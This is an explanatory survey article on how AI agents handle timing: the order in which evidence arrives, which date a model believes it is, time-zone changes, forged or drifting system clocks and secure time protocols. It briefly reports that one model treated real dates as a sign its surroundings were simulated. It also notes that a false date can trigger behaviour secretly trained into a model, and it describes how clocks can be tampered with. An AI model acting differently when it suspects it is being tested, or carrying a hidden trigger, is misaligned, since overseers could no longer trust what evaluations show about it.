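The models also ran with little or no reasoning, so the effects might be smaller in agents that reason at length. Terra's shift in the software-release task was 83 points with reasoning off and 37 at a low setting, partly because the low setting made it choose the target more often to begin with. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the position of the relevant document in the prompt affected reasoning models' performance less than that of other models.

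The study couldn't measure whether changing the order causes mistakes, because none of the six decisions had a correct answer. Order seems to matter less when one answer is clearly right. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the US law-school admission test, shuffling the answer choices made no significant difference to the accuracy of any of eight models. The leading models changed their answer on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions.

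*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites one explanation from earlier work, that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices. This can happen with difficult judgements even when one answer is better. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared a research design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often picked the sound design in one order but not the other. Order probably affects an agent choosing between suppliers with different strengths more than one looking up a platform number.

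### What a search agent looks for next

In Moafi and Vashagh's tests, the agent had all the evidence before it made its final decision. If an agent acts on the first few results, their order may also change what evidence it ends up with. Ren, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026), using questions that do have right answers. They gave each agent six documents and withheld one that it needed but could find with a search.

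One question required comparing the death dates of two film directors. In one run, a page naming one of them, K. Subash, was among the first two documents, so the agent searched for his biography, found his death date and could answer the question. In another run, the page came later, and the agent used its only search to find out who the director was. It eventually had his name but could not answer the question.

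One study ran each question with its six documents arriving in eight different orders, twice per order. It subtracted the disagreement between repeats of the same order from the disagreement between different orders. When agents had to decide after two documents, changing the order added 12 to 24 percentage points of disagreement about which documents they retrieved. Sorting the two documents before the model read them made almost no difference, because the other four still hadn't arrived. Waiting for all six removed most of the effect.

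Even after all six documents had arrived, agents that had decided early still disagreed about what to look for next, by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than repeat runs did. On one set of comparison questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash found the missing document in 13% of runs when it decided early and 80% when it waited. Waiting also raised its accuracy from 60% to 90%.

Waiting isn't always better. On two other sets of questions, waiting changed accuracy much less. When GPT-5.6 Luna could search a second time, it was slightly more accurate when it decided early (43.6%) than when it waited (40.9%). However, deciding early still made the evidence it gathered depend more on the order in which results arrived.

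Ren and colleagues also proved that an agent can't always decide early and ignore the order of arrival without a cost. Suppose there are three possible sets of documents, each calling for a different search, and all three could begin with the same two documents. An agent whose decision after two documents must not depend on the order has to treat all three sets alike. If one search can find only one of the three missing documents, the agent will fail in at least two-thirds of cases on average, even when the two documents it has received show which search it needs. In general, if there are k such sets and one search can serve at most b of them, the average failure rate is at least

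1 − b/k.

Agents that coordinate subagents may face a similar problem. In *Async-RBench* (2026), nine agents had an average success rate of 29.7% when the subagents' reports arrived together and 26.0% when they arrived separately. All nine did worse with separate reports. In a database-recovery task with separate reports, two agents started work before any had arrived and filled in records based on assumptions. Both had succeeded when the reports arrived together, but a few such cases don't prove that the delivery method caused the failures.

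Ren and colleagues' remedy, Confluent Evidence Acquisition, divides a question into subquestions and starts work on each one when all of its own documents have arrived. If two subquestions need the same search slot, the one with the higher preset priority gets it. This priority rule matters as much as waiting for the documents, because giving a contested slot to whichever subquestion finished first added 21.6 points of disagreement.

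With plans written by a model, the method brought disagreement to within one point of the level seen in repeat runs. Compared with deciding after two documents, it raised accuracy from 38.5% to 51.1% on one set of questions and from 38.9% to 42.5% on another, and made no difference on a third. Most of these plans, including at least 92% of those in the second and third sets, contained only one line of inquiry, in which case the method waits for all the documents. Even on questions with two separate lines of inquiry, it cut the average response time only from 27.3 to 26.5 seconds compared with waiting for all the documents, because the final answer still depends on both lines.

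## What date the agent thinks it is

An agent also has to know what day it is. In the ticket example, it had to work out the date of "next Friday" before it could look up fares.

A language model has no built-in clock and generates text from the text and images in its context. Its estimate of the current date can come from its training data, a date that software places in its instructions, timestamps elsewhere in its context, or a tool that returns the time.

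A model with only its training data to go on tends to give a date near the end of that data. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users reported that the same model gave the right date in Google's app and a date from the previous year in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Someone replied that the app gives the model tools such as web search, while AI Studio gives it none by default.

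It can be hard to correct such a model in conversation. Storyboard18 describes how Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried to convince Gemini 3 that it was November 2025. He showed it news articles and screenshots, but the model called them fabricated and kept answering that it was 2024. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on its search tool, and the model accepted the date once it could look up the headlines itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes cited real 2026 dates as evidence that its surroundings were simulated. In 12% of answers its reason was that the date was 2026, and in 1% it was that several sources agreed on the date.

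Models are good at dating text from the period they trained on, even when it contains no dates. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna undated economic figures and headlines for 147 different months. The model named the exact month in 81% of queries. Its answers were off by more than a month only for August and September 2026, apparently because its training data ended before then. The skill therefore fails for the present, which is the period an agent usually needs to identify.

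### Four sources and four answers

Suppose a user in Tokyo has an agent that runs at 7 a.m. every day and reserves an office desk for the following day. On Thursday 3 December 2026, it should reserve one for Friday 4 December. In this invented case, each source of the date leads to a different mistake:

| Source of the date | What the model has | Day it would reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text that ends in 2025 | A day in 2025 |
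| Instructions from the start of the conversation | Monday 30 November | Tuesday 1 December |
| The latest email in the context | Tuesday 1 December | Wednesday 2 December |
| A time tool | Wednesday 2 December, 22:00 UTC | Thursday 3 December |

Tokyo is nine hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the reference for time zones. The tool's answer is correct, but the model still has to convert it to Tokyo time. The date in the instructions accurately records when the conversation began, and the date in the email accurately records when it was written. The agent goes wrong if it treats either as today's date.

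### Dates that expire during a run

A date in an agent's instructions can become wrong during a long task. In June 2026, a user of Cursor's coding tool described a case in the forum post *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date*. The user kept incoming files in folders named by date and asked the agent, in Japanese, to handle today's batch. The agent processed the folder for 22 June until the user pointed out that it was the 23rd. According to a reply, the date the agent receives at the start of a chat does not update after midnight, and the summary of a long chat can also still point to the previous day's folder.

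Developers have a reason not to update the date in the prompt. As with Codex, the provider can reuse earlier computation only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. A clock reading near the beginning would change with every request, so the model would have to reprocess everything after it.

The agent framework OpenClaw avoids the problem by leaving the current time out of its opening instructions. According to OpenClaw's *Date and time*, the only time-related content there is the user's time zone and a direction to run a tool whenever the model needs the date, time or day of the week. OpenClaw also stamps each incoming message with the weekday and the time to the second, and can add the time elapsed since the previous message. New messages go at the end of the prompt, so these timestamps leave the earlier text unchanged.

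### Two versions of the current year

Telling a model the right year changes its answer when someone asks what year it is, but may not change everything else that depends on the year. To test this, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* to measure which year a model treats as current. One was to ask the model directly, in ten different wordings, and they called its answer the declarative year.

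The other measure, the associative year, comes from grammar. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared how likely it was to continue in the past tense ("was" or "were") with how likely it was to use the present or future ("is", "are" or "will"). The associative year is the first year y for which

P(past | y) < P(present or future | y).

If a model prefers "was" after "In 2022 there" and "will" after "In 2023 there", its associative year is 2023.

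A model picks up the associative year while learning to predict text. In 13 models given only this general training, that year fell on average within ten months of the end of the training data. The declarative year settles later, when developers train the model to follow instructions. Before that stage, the small open model OLMo2-1B gave years that varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the instruction data, it answered 2223.

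They then told a version of this model, in its instructions, that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. When asked, the model gave the stated year for 94.6% of the 351 years, but its associative year matched for only 1.7%. Larger models varied widely. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year when asked, and its associative year matched 53% of the time, compared with 1% for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma 3 27B followed the instruction less than a third of the time on either measure. Editing a model's weights could change either the year it gave when asked or its associative year, but no edit changed both.

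The 1.7% figure probably overstates the problem for agents. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the researchers stated, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 targets. It matched six of those 12. An agent in 2026 needs its sense of the year to shift by only a year or two, while most of the test required a shift of decades or centuries. The study also measured verb tenses in single sentences, so it doesn't show how often an agent would book the wrong date.

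There is some evidence that agents show the same bias towards their training period when they carry out tasks. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) tested agents that search for legal material, where the right answer depends on which law applied at the time. Ordinary agents' searches were biased towards the end of their training data. The researchers then trained an agent on questions tied to particular dates, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This agent wrote more than 500 searches that mentioned a time, while other agents built on the same model wrote between 97 and 227.

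### The same questions on every date of 2024

The date in a prompt can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions for every date of 2024, changing only the date in the system prompt, the instructions that software places before the conversation. They used settings that made each model's answers repeatable. Three of the six datasets contained multiple-choice questions, and the other three covered arithmetic, programming and translation.

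| Task | Gap between best and worst date, average over models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Arithmetic problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Programming | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

Translation scores also changed. On one multiple-choice dataset, changing the date from 26 to 27 June swapped the rankings of the two best models. OpenAI's servers insert the date for GPT-5.1, and the model's scores varied by up to 4 points over a week in December 2025, although two runs on the same date always gave the same score.

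Accuracy showed no common trend over the year, and no date was consistently better. A date that helped one model was equally likely to help or hurt another. The researchers also tried six wordings of the system prompt with one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on one dataset varied as much across the wordings as across the dates, with a standard deviation of 0.78% of the average score in both cases.

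Each gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst scores across several hundred dates, which makes it look large. If scores vary randomly in a bell curve, the highest and lowest of that many scores lie about six standard deviations apart. A gap of six points would then mean that the score for a typical date is only about one point from the average.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues checked that the answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't depend on the date, so their results measure sensitivity to prompts. A different date can change an early word in a solution, which can then change the rest. This fits the larger effect on arithmetic, where the models wrote out their steps. The results don't show whether a model can recognize that an appointment has passed or count the days until a deadline, and a model that gets the same score on every date of the year could still reserve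 a desk for the wrong day.

A developer who tests one version of an agent on Monday and another on Tuesday could mistake the effect of the date for an improvement. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt during tests, or using the same date every time and reporting it. An agent that makes real appointments still needs the actual date.

### A correct conversion and a missed appointment

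An agent that knows the date and converts the time by the latest published rules can still send its user to an appointment an hour late, because governments sometimes change their time zones. In 2026, British Columbia decided to stay on daylight saving time permanently. The Washington Examiner's *How is British Columbia going to get rid of daylight saving time?* quotes the province's statement that clocks would not go back on 1 November.

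Most software takes such rules from a public time zone database. When Lee (2026), in *B.C. Permanent Daylight Savings*, asked its mailing list about the change on 1 April, the answer was that the new rule was ready but still awaiting release. Suppose that on the same day a user in Vancouver asked an agent to add a clinic appointment to a calendar that stores times in UTC:

1. The clinic offers 10:00 on Tuesday 3 November, and the agent picks the right date and time zone.
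2. The software applies the latest released rules, under which Vancouver is eight hours behind UTC in November. It stores the appointment as 18:00 UTC.
3. Months later, the user's phone receives the new rules, which keep Vancouver seven hours behind UTC all year.
4. On 3 November, the phone correctly converts 18:00 UTC to 11:00 in Vancouver. The clinic expected the user at 10:00.

*Google Calendar Warns B.C. Users as Clocks Stay Put November 1* (Quintet, 2026) reported that Google Calendar was flagging events that might appear an hour late in British Columbia, Alberta and Manitoba. In *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (The Canadian Press, 2026), information technology experts warned of missed surgeries and late deliveries. These warnings were issued in advance, so they don't show how many people missed anything.

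The calendar would have been right if it had stored "10:00, America/Vancouver", using the database's name for the zone, and recalculated the UTC time after the rules changed. Storing "10:00, UTC−8" would not have helped, because the offset changed.

A calendar can't treat every event this way, though. If the user has a video call with a London office at 18:00 London time, the call stays at 18:00 UTC and moves from 10:00 to 11:00 in Vancouver. The correct handling depends on which place sets the event's time. The user's request often doesn't specify this, so an agent may have to infer it or ask.

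### Dates that anyone can write

Many of the dates an agent reads come from people it has no reason to trust. Whoever writes a web page can put any date on it or say it was "updated this morning". The model receives that date as text in its context, just as it receives a date from the operating system. It can judge whether the date seems plausible, but it can't tell from the text alone who wrote it or when.

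Whether a date seems plausible to a model is a poor test of whether it is correct, because models can reject true dates and accept false ones. Gemini 3 rejected true evidence that it was 2025, while van Adrichem and colleagues' small model accepted nearly every year they gave it, including years two centuries away. A false year can also trigger behaviour that someone has secretly trained into a model.

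No published test appears to have given a working agent a false current date as an attack and measured what it did. The nearest test concerns search results. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models, including GPT-4o, rank 100 passages by relevance to a question. They then gave the passages invented publication dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank them again. In the new rankings, the top ten passages were 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved 95 places.

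The researchers also gave four open models pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. After each model chose one, they dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. This reversed up to 25% of the choices on average.

Some of this may be the general sensitivity to prompts that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling of the list, even a random one, would have made the top ten newer. Giving both passages in a pair the same date would show how many reversals come from the added text alone. If models do favour recent dates, a page can easily gain that advantage. Fang and colleagues point out that a trivial edit, such as fixing a typo, can reset a page's "last updated" date.

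Software outside the model can record some dates more reliably than the model can. For example, it can record when it fetched a page, separately from any date the page displays. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Code attaches the last-modified time to the agent's memory files so that the model can judge which memories are fresh.

A memory file's automatic timestamp shows when the file was last written to, not when the information in it was true. If an agent copies a fare from a year-old page into its memory today, the file will have today's date. The same happens if an attacker gets a false statement into the memory. The timestamp can also be wrong if the machine's clock is wrong.

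### Supplying the time and doing the arithmetic

A time tool gives the agent the current time only if the model calls it. Su and colleagues tested models on users returning to old conversations. Four models almost always called the tool when the prompt contained no date, but did so in only 30 of 168 answers when it contained one. That date was correct, so skipping the tool did no harm. If the models behave the same way when the date is old, a stale date in the instructions will make them less likely to run the check that would correct it. A fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the tool only once in 42 answers without a date, so the software has to supply the time to a model like that.

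The software can do this by adding a fresh timestamp to the newest message. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Clock-in-Prompt Is a Correctness Boundary, Not a Log Field* recommends doing so at every step that depends on the time, which adds a few dozen tokens. It also recommends including the day of the week, UTC offset and time zone name. Services such as Slack and Discord write times in different formats, so OpenClaw keeps the original timestamp on their messages and adds a standard one in UTC.

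Models often treat a past event as still to come even when they know the date. When Su and colleagues put the current date in the prompt, the number of answers with this error fell from 71 to 28 of 118. Running the clock tool on the model's behalf reduced the number from 73 to 32 of 124. The note described earlier, which told the model that the event had passed, removed the error completely. The error also disappeared when the user asked for advice as of a named date. It was no less common after a longer absence. With the clock reading supplied, the models made the error in 18 of 93 cases a month after the event and in 30 of 93 after four months.

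Ordinary code can compare two dates without error, and it is also better than language models at calendar arithmetic. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on questions about clock changes, unusual time zones and the international date line. For example, one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m. when the clocks go forward. On 500 questions in everyday language, GPT-5-nano gave exactly the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 58%. The open models that produced usable answers scored between 10% and 28%. Further training raised the scores of four open models to between 75% and 87% on computer-generated questions, but those with valid results on the everyday-language questions scored only 37% to 45% on that set.

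These are small models, and the test limited their answers to 128 tokens, which left little room to work out the answer. The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do much better. Even so, an agent can call the same kind of standard programming library that the researchers used to generate the computer-made questions. The model then only has to turn the user's words into a request, such as "the day after 3 December 2026 in Tokyo", and the code returns the date.

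When the clocks go back, 1:30 a.m. happens twice in one night. If a user wants a taxi at 1:30 that night, a library can return both moments, but code can't determine which one the user meant, so the agent has to ask.

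## System clocks that are wrong or forged

The date libraries and time tools that agents use all read a machine's clock. If that clock is a day slow, an agent that does everything else correctly will still reserve a desk for the wrong day. The clock may be wrong because the hardware drifted, a programmer made a mistake, or somebody tampered with it.

### From a quartz crystal to a satellite

*SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of digital clock security, divides a machine's timekeeping into hardware, software and network. The hardware includes an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal, which produces a regular electrical signal, and a counter that adds up the signal's cycles from when the machine was switched on. The operating system uses the oscillator's frequency to convert the count into seconds. At 24 million cycles per second, for example, a count of 86.4 billion means the machine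 has been on for an hour. To get the date and time of day, the system also needs a starting point, which usually comes from the network.

The crystal's frequency varies with temperature, so the clock drifts. Nasrullah and Anwar estimate that a machine with a cheap crystal and no outside correction can drift by several minutes a day. That looks too high, since even Cox's wristwatch gained only about five seconds a day.

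Most computers correct their clocks using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, 2010) describes a hierarchy of servers. Those at the top get the time from a reference such as a GPS receiver, and each lower level gets it from the level above. By default, a computer requests the time from a server about every 1 to 17 minutes.

Power grids, factories and trading firms often need more precision than NTP provides, so they use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP). With network cards that timestamp messages in hardware, PTP can keep clocks on a local network within a microsecond of one another. GPS satellites, whose clocks are closely synchronized, broadcast one-way signals, and a receiver calculates its position and the time from the differences in when those signals arrive.

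Agents in the cloud often run in virtual machines. A hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, supplies each with its own counter and timer, so a virtual machine's clock is only as trustworthy as its hypervisor.

### Two correct clocks that appear 50 milliseconds apart

NTP compares two clocks using four timestamps. The client, the machine asking for the time, sends a request at T1 and receives the reply at T4, both by its own clock. The server receives the request at T2 and replies at T3, by the server's clock. Mills gives the difference between the clocks, called the offset, as

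θ = ½ × [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)].

Suppose both clocks are exactly right, but the request takes 10 milliseconds to arrive and the reply takes 110. The client sends the request at 0, the server receives it at 10 and replies immediately, and the reply arrives at 120. The formula gives

θ = ½ × [(10 − 0) + (10 − 120)] = −50 milliseconds.

The server's clock appears to be 50 milliseconds behind. If the client acted on this single measurement, it would set its own correct clock back by that much.

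The error arises because the formula assumes that the messages took equally long in both directions, 60 milliseconds each way. In general, the error is

(outward delay − return delay) / 2.

Equal delays cancel, however long they are. The client can't measure the two delays separately, because timing a message in one direction requires two clocks that already agree.

Authenticating the messages doesn't prevent this error. Authentication proves that the server sent the reply and that nobody changed it, but in the example all four timestamps are true and unaltered. Someone can cause the error just by delaying the reply. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* states that cryptography offers no feasible way to prevent this.

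The error can't exceed half the round trip, or 60 milliseconds in the example, because neither delay can be less than zero. NTP clients normally reject a server if the round trip, measured all the way to its reference clock, exceeds one second, which limits the error to half a second.

A clock error of half a second is serious for a power grid but hardly matters to an agent that takes forty seconds to make a purchase. To shift an agent's clock by a day, an attacker would need to run a false time server, exploit an unauthenticated connection or control the machine.

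### A third of a second after 100 hours

Faulty arithmetic can also produce the wrong time, even when the clock counts correctly. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

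The computer stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part. Its registers held only 24 bits, so the conversion lost some precision, and the loss grew with the count. As a result, the radar looked for the missile farther and farther from its actual position.

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the calculated time | Shift in the radar's search area |
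|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours, the missile fell outside the search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The error grew by just under one microsecond per second, about a sixtieth of the drift of Cox's wristwatch. It was dangerous because it accumulated for days and a Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound. The fault lay in the conversion, so a better oscillator would not have helped. A restart, which took no more than 90 seconds, set the count back to zero, so restarting the system every few hours would have prevented the failure.

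On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, but officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for long enough to lose a target. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

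Developers could make the same assumption about an agent that usually finishes within an hour. A one-hour test of the Patriot would have shown a shift of only seven metres.

### A negative duration at Cloudflare

The Cloudflare outage that Cox traced to a leap second began at midnight UTC on 1 January 2017. According to the company's own account, Graham-Cumming's *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, the fault was in software that looks up the network addresses of websites. It timed several internal servers' responses by subtracting one wall-clock reading from another, then favoured the faster servers.

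The servers normally answered within a few milliseconds. If the clock went back one second during a five-millisecond lookup, the measured time would be minus 995 milliseconds. The software averaged its measurements, so a single bad one did no harm, but after a few of them the average became negative. The software passed this average to a random number function that stops with an error when it receives a negative value. The program therefore failed some time after the faulty measurement, in a different part of the code.

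At the peak, the fault affected about 0.2% of address lookups at Cloudflare, and fewer than 1% of web requests returned an error. Engineers repaired the worst-affected machines within 90 minutes and the rest by 06:45 UTC. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* says such a failure should not have been a surprise by then.

The fix changed one character in the code so that the software no longer recorded negative values. This prevented the crash, but some measurements could still be wrong. A lookup that took 1.5 seconds across the leap second would appear to take half a second, which looks normal. A monotonic clock would have prevented both errors, but Go did not yet offer one to programmers.

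### What depends on the clock in an agent deployment

Many security checks also need the right time. SIDN's *Security for Network Time Protocol standardised in RFC 8915* lists several, including TLS, which protects web connections, and Kerberos, which handles logins. An agent uses TLS for almost every page it loads and every online tool it calls. The table shows what could happen if the clock behind a check jumped by an hour. The examples follow from how such checks usually work, and details vary between programs.

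| What uses the clock | If the clock jumps back an hour | If the clock jumps forward an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate check on a website | Accepts a certificate that expired within the last hour | Rejects a certificate with less than an hour left |
| Access token that lasts an hour | The agent's software keeps using the token after it has expired | The software discards a token that still works |
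| Job scheduled for 7 a.m. | May run twice | May run early or not at all |
| Limit of 100 payments an hour | May block payments for an extra hour | Starts a new hour early and allows up to 200 payments |
| Replay protection, which rejects copies of old requests | Accepts an hour-old request as new | Rejects new requests as too old |
| Audit log | New entries appear to come before older ones | An hour appears to be missing |

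A clock error of half a second would hardly affect any of these except the audit log, where two entries a tenth of a second apart could be recorded in the wrong order. Ordering the entries by Lamport's counters would at least keep each cause before its effect.

The effect of a wrong clock also depends on whose clock it is. If the bank counts the payments by its own clock, changing the clock on the agent's machine doesn't raise the limit. The same applies to the time-limited reservations that Santos-Grueiro proposed for approvals, as long as the service receiving the request checks the expiry time. Limits and expiry times are therefore safer when they're checked on a machine the agent can't change. An agent with administrator rights could change its own machine's clock for a harmless reason, such as testing how a program behaves on New Year's Day, and then fail to set it back.

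### Forged time in power grids, vehicles and factories

Designers of early time protocols did little to prevent tampering. According to IETF Journal's *A New Security Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, the time of day was not secret, security checks added delay, and the risk of attack seemed low.

Nasrullah and Anwar describe three effects of tampering. A clock can jump to another time, run at the wrong rate, or become so erratic that its readings are less precise. They found weaknesses in every layer of timekeeping:

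- In hardware, anyone with physical access can change a crystal's frequency by heating it.
- In software, anyone who gains full control of the operating system can set the clock, and a compromised hypervisor can change the time in every virtual machine it runs.
- On the network, an attacker can delay or forge time messages, and GPS receivers can accept false signals that are stronger than the real ones.

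Kwon and colleagues showed experimentally that a handful of malicious servers in a public NTP pool could disrupt clocks across entire countries.

Most of the survey's examples concern cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment), such as an unstable factory controller and a self-driving car whose sensors are no longer in sync. In an example closer to office work, someone signing a digital contract sets a device's clock back to before the other side added an unfavourable clause, and later denies having agreed to the clause. The survey's examples are mostly scenarios based on earlier research, not recorded incidents.

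In a later study of PTP, *Breaking Precision Time*, Soomro and Anwar (2025) tested attacks by someone who controls the machine whose clock is being synchronized. They used two small test boards, one as the time server and the other as its client, and interfered with timekeeping inside the client without changing the network messages. In one test, the clock stayed wrong by a few microseconds, but the synchronization software's corrections settled near zero, as they would for a correct clock. In others, the error grew steadily or fluctuated. Message authentication could not have detected these attacks, because every message was genuine.

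Soomro and Anwar argue that such errors could corrupt logs and make scheduled actions run early or late, but they measured only the clocks. An error of a few microseconds can matter to a power grid but not to a train booking. An attacker with this much control could also change the clock by a day, though they could harm an agent more directly in many other ways.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), a study of factory networks, found that shifting the timing of messages without forging any clock made intrusions harder to detect in some kinds of traffic but had almost no effect in others.

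None of these studies tested a language-model agent. Agents run on ordinary computers, so the weaknesses in clocks and operating systems apply to them too. It is less clear how an agent would behave with a forged clock. It might notice that the date on today's news doesn't match the clock, or it might dismiss the news as fabricated, as Gemini 3 did when it had the wrong date. An experiment to test this would have to change the system clock during a realistic task and measure what the agent does.

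### Authenticated time and several sources

Network Time Security (NTS), the IETF's security extension for NTP, lets a client verify a time server's identity and authenticate its replies. This prevents outsiders from forging or changing the replies, but a malicious server can still send a false time that passes authentication.

A client also needs to know the date before it can safely ask for the time, because it must check the server's certificate, which is valid only between two dates. The IETF suggests that a machine regularly save the current time to permanent storage. If a machine last did this on 1 December 2026 and its clock resets to 1970 when it restarts, it can still reject any certificate that expired before 1 December 2026. The client should also check that the time it receives falls within the certificate's validity period.

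An attacker may try to bypass NTS by making the secure connection fail, hoping the client will switch to ordinary NTP. The IETF therefore recommends that clients never switch without the user's explicit consent.

Asking several independent servers for the time helps against a dishonest one. If four servers agree to within a few milliseconds and a fifth is an hour ahead, the client can ignore the fifth. *NTP Extention with Khronos* (Rozen-Schiff, 2024) proposes a defence of this kind against attackers who interfere with time messages or take over servers. Nasrullah and Anwar describe it as picking servers at random and tolerating some false answers. But servers controlled by one operator are not independent, and if all the replies pass through the same router, whoever controls it can delay them all.

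Nasrullah and Anwar cite a proof that a network can rule out delay attacks completely only if time messages always take the shortest route, which the internet doesn't guarantee. Even so, using NTS with several servers works well for an agent. NTS prevents the router's owner from forging the time, and delaying messages can shift the clock by at most half the round-trip time, which keeps the error small.

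Some machines start without the correct time. NTP's calculations require the client's clock to be within 34 years of the server's, or 68 years in some versions. A machine whose clock starts at 1 January 1970, the date from which many systems count time, is outside the shorter range in 2026. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol that securely gives such machines an approximate time, which is enough to check most certificates. The protocol also gives clients a standard way to report servers whose times conflict, though the reports help only if somebody acts on them. The IESG, which approves IETF documents, has approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol.

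None of these methods protects a clock from someone who controls the operating system. Some processors have a protected area that can keep its own time, but Nasrullah and Anwar see two problems with existing designs. Programs that need this time must run inside the protected area, which puts other sensitive data there at risk, and the designs don't securely synchronize the clock with the outside world. Nasrullah and Anwar propose a counter that no software can change, with a separate processor to synchronize it, but they haven't built one.

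### Monotonic clocks and time as an interval

A monotonic clock protects durations from jumps in the wall clock, but it would not have prevented the Patriot failure, because the Patriot's count never went backwards.

A monotonic clock can still run at the wrong rate. On Linux, network time corrections speed up or slow down the standard monotonic clock, and a compromised hypervisor can do the same in a virtual machine. The clock's readings also can't be compared with those from another machine or from before a restart, so checking an expiry date requires a wall clock.

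Google's database Spanner measures and reports wall-clock error. *Spanner* (Wang, Saito and colleagues, 2012) describes an interface that gives a program the earliest and latest possible values of the current time instead of a single value. Lecture slides from Princeton University (2024) put the average uncertainty at 4 milliseconds either way.

According to another set of Princeton University slides, this uncertainty is 1 millisecond just after a server synchronizes its clock. It then grows by 200 microseconds per second, the maximum clock drift that Google assumes, until the server synchronizes again about 30 seconds later. By then it has reached 7 milliseconds, so the average is 4 milliseconds.

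Spanner uses the interval to put transactions in order. Lecture notes from the University of Washington explain that it stamps each transaction with the latest time it could be, then waits until that time has certainly passed. Suppose the clock reads 14:00:00.000, give or take 4 milliseconds. Spanner stamps the transaction 14:00:00.004 and delays it by about 8 milliseconds, until the clock reads about 14:00:00.008. Any transaction that starts after the wait, even on another continent, will get a later timestamp, so the timestamps match the real order.

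The method depends on clocks staying within the assumed drift. Accidental failures seem rare, since the Princeton slides report that faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks. But an attacker who can change a clock could push it past that limit. Nasrullah and Anwar add that an attacker could slow such a database just by increasing the uncertainty, because every transaction would then wait longer.

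The software around an agent can treat expiry times in the same way. Suppose a token expires at 14:00:00 and the machine's clock is accurate to within two seconds. The token could expire when the clock reads anything from 13:59:58 to 14:00:02, so the software should renew it before 13:59:58. If the machine lost contact with its time servers for a day, Google's drift limit would add about 17 seconds to the uncertainty, and the software would have to renew its tokens that much earlier.

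## Missed deadlines, timeouts and retries

An agent with an accurate clock can still act too late. For example, its payment for a seat may reach a booking site after the site's ten-minute hold has expired. Engineers who build flight controls and medical devices can prove in advance that a program will meet its deadlines, but only if they know the longest time each step can take, which nobody knows for a call to a language model.

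### How engineers guarantee a deadline

A proof that tasks will meet their deadlines starts from the worst-case execution time, the longest that a piece of code can take on a particular processor. Analysts put an upper bound on how many times each loop can repeat, find the slowest path through the code and allow for hardware delays. They then use scheduling analysis to check whether all the tasks sharing the processor can finish on time.

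Suppose a spacecraft's computer runs three tasks, and each must finish before it is due to run again. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Priority | Runs every | Worst-case execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move data over the main bus | High | 10 ms | 2 ms |
| Communications | Medium | 50 ms | 12 ms |
| Weather measurements | Low | 50 ms | 5 ms |

A higher-priority task can interrupt a lower one. A task's worst-case response time R is the longest it can take from becoming ready to finishing:

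R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / T_j⌉ × C_j

C is the task's own execution time, and B is the longest it can wait for a lower-priority task to release a shared resource. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs for C_j once every T_j. The brackets round up to give the number of times task j can interrupt.

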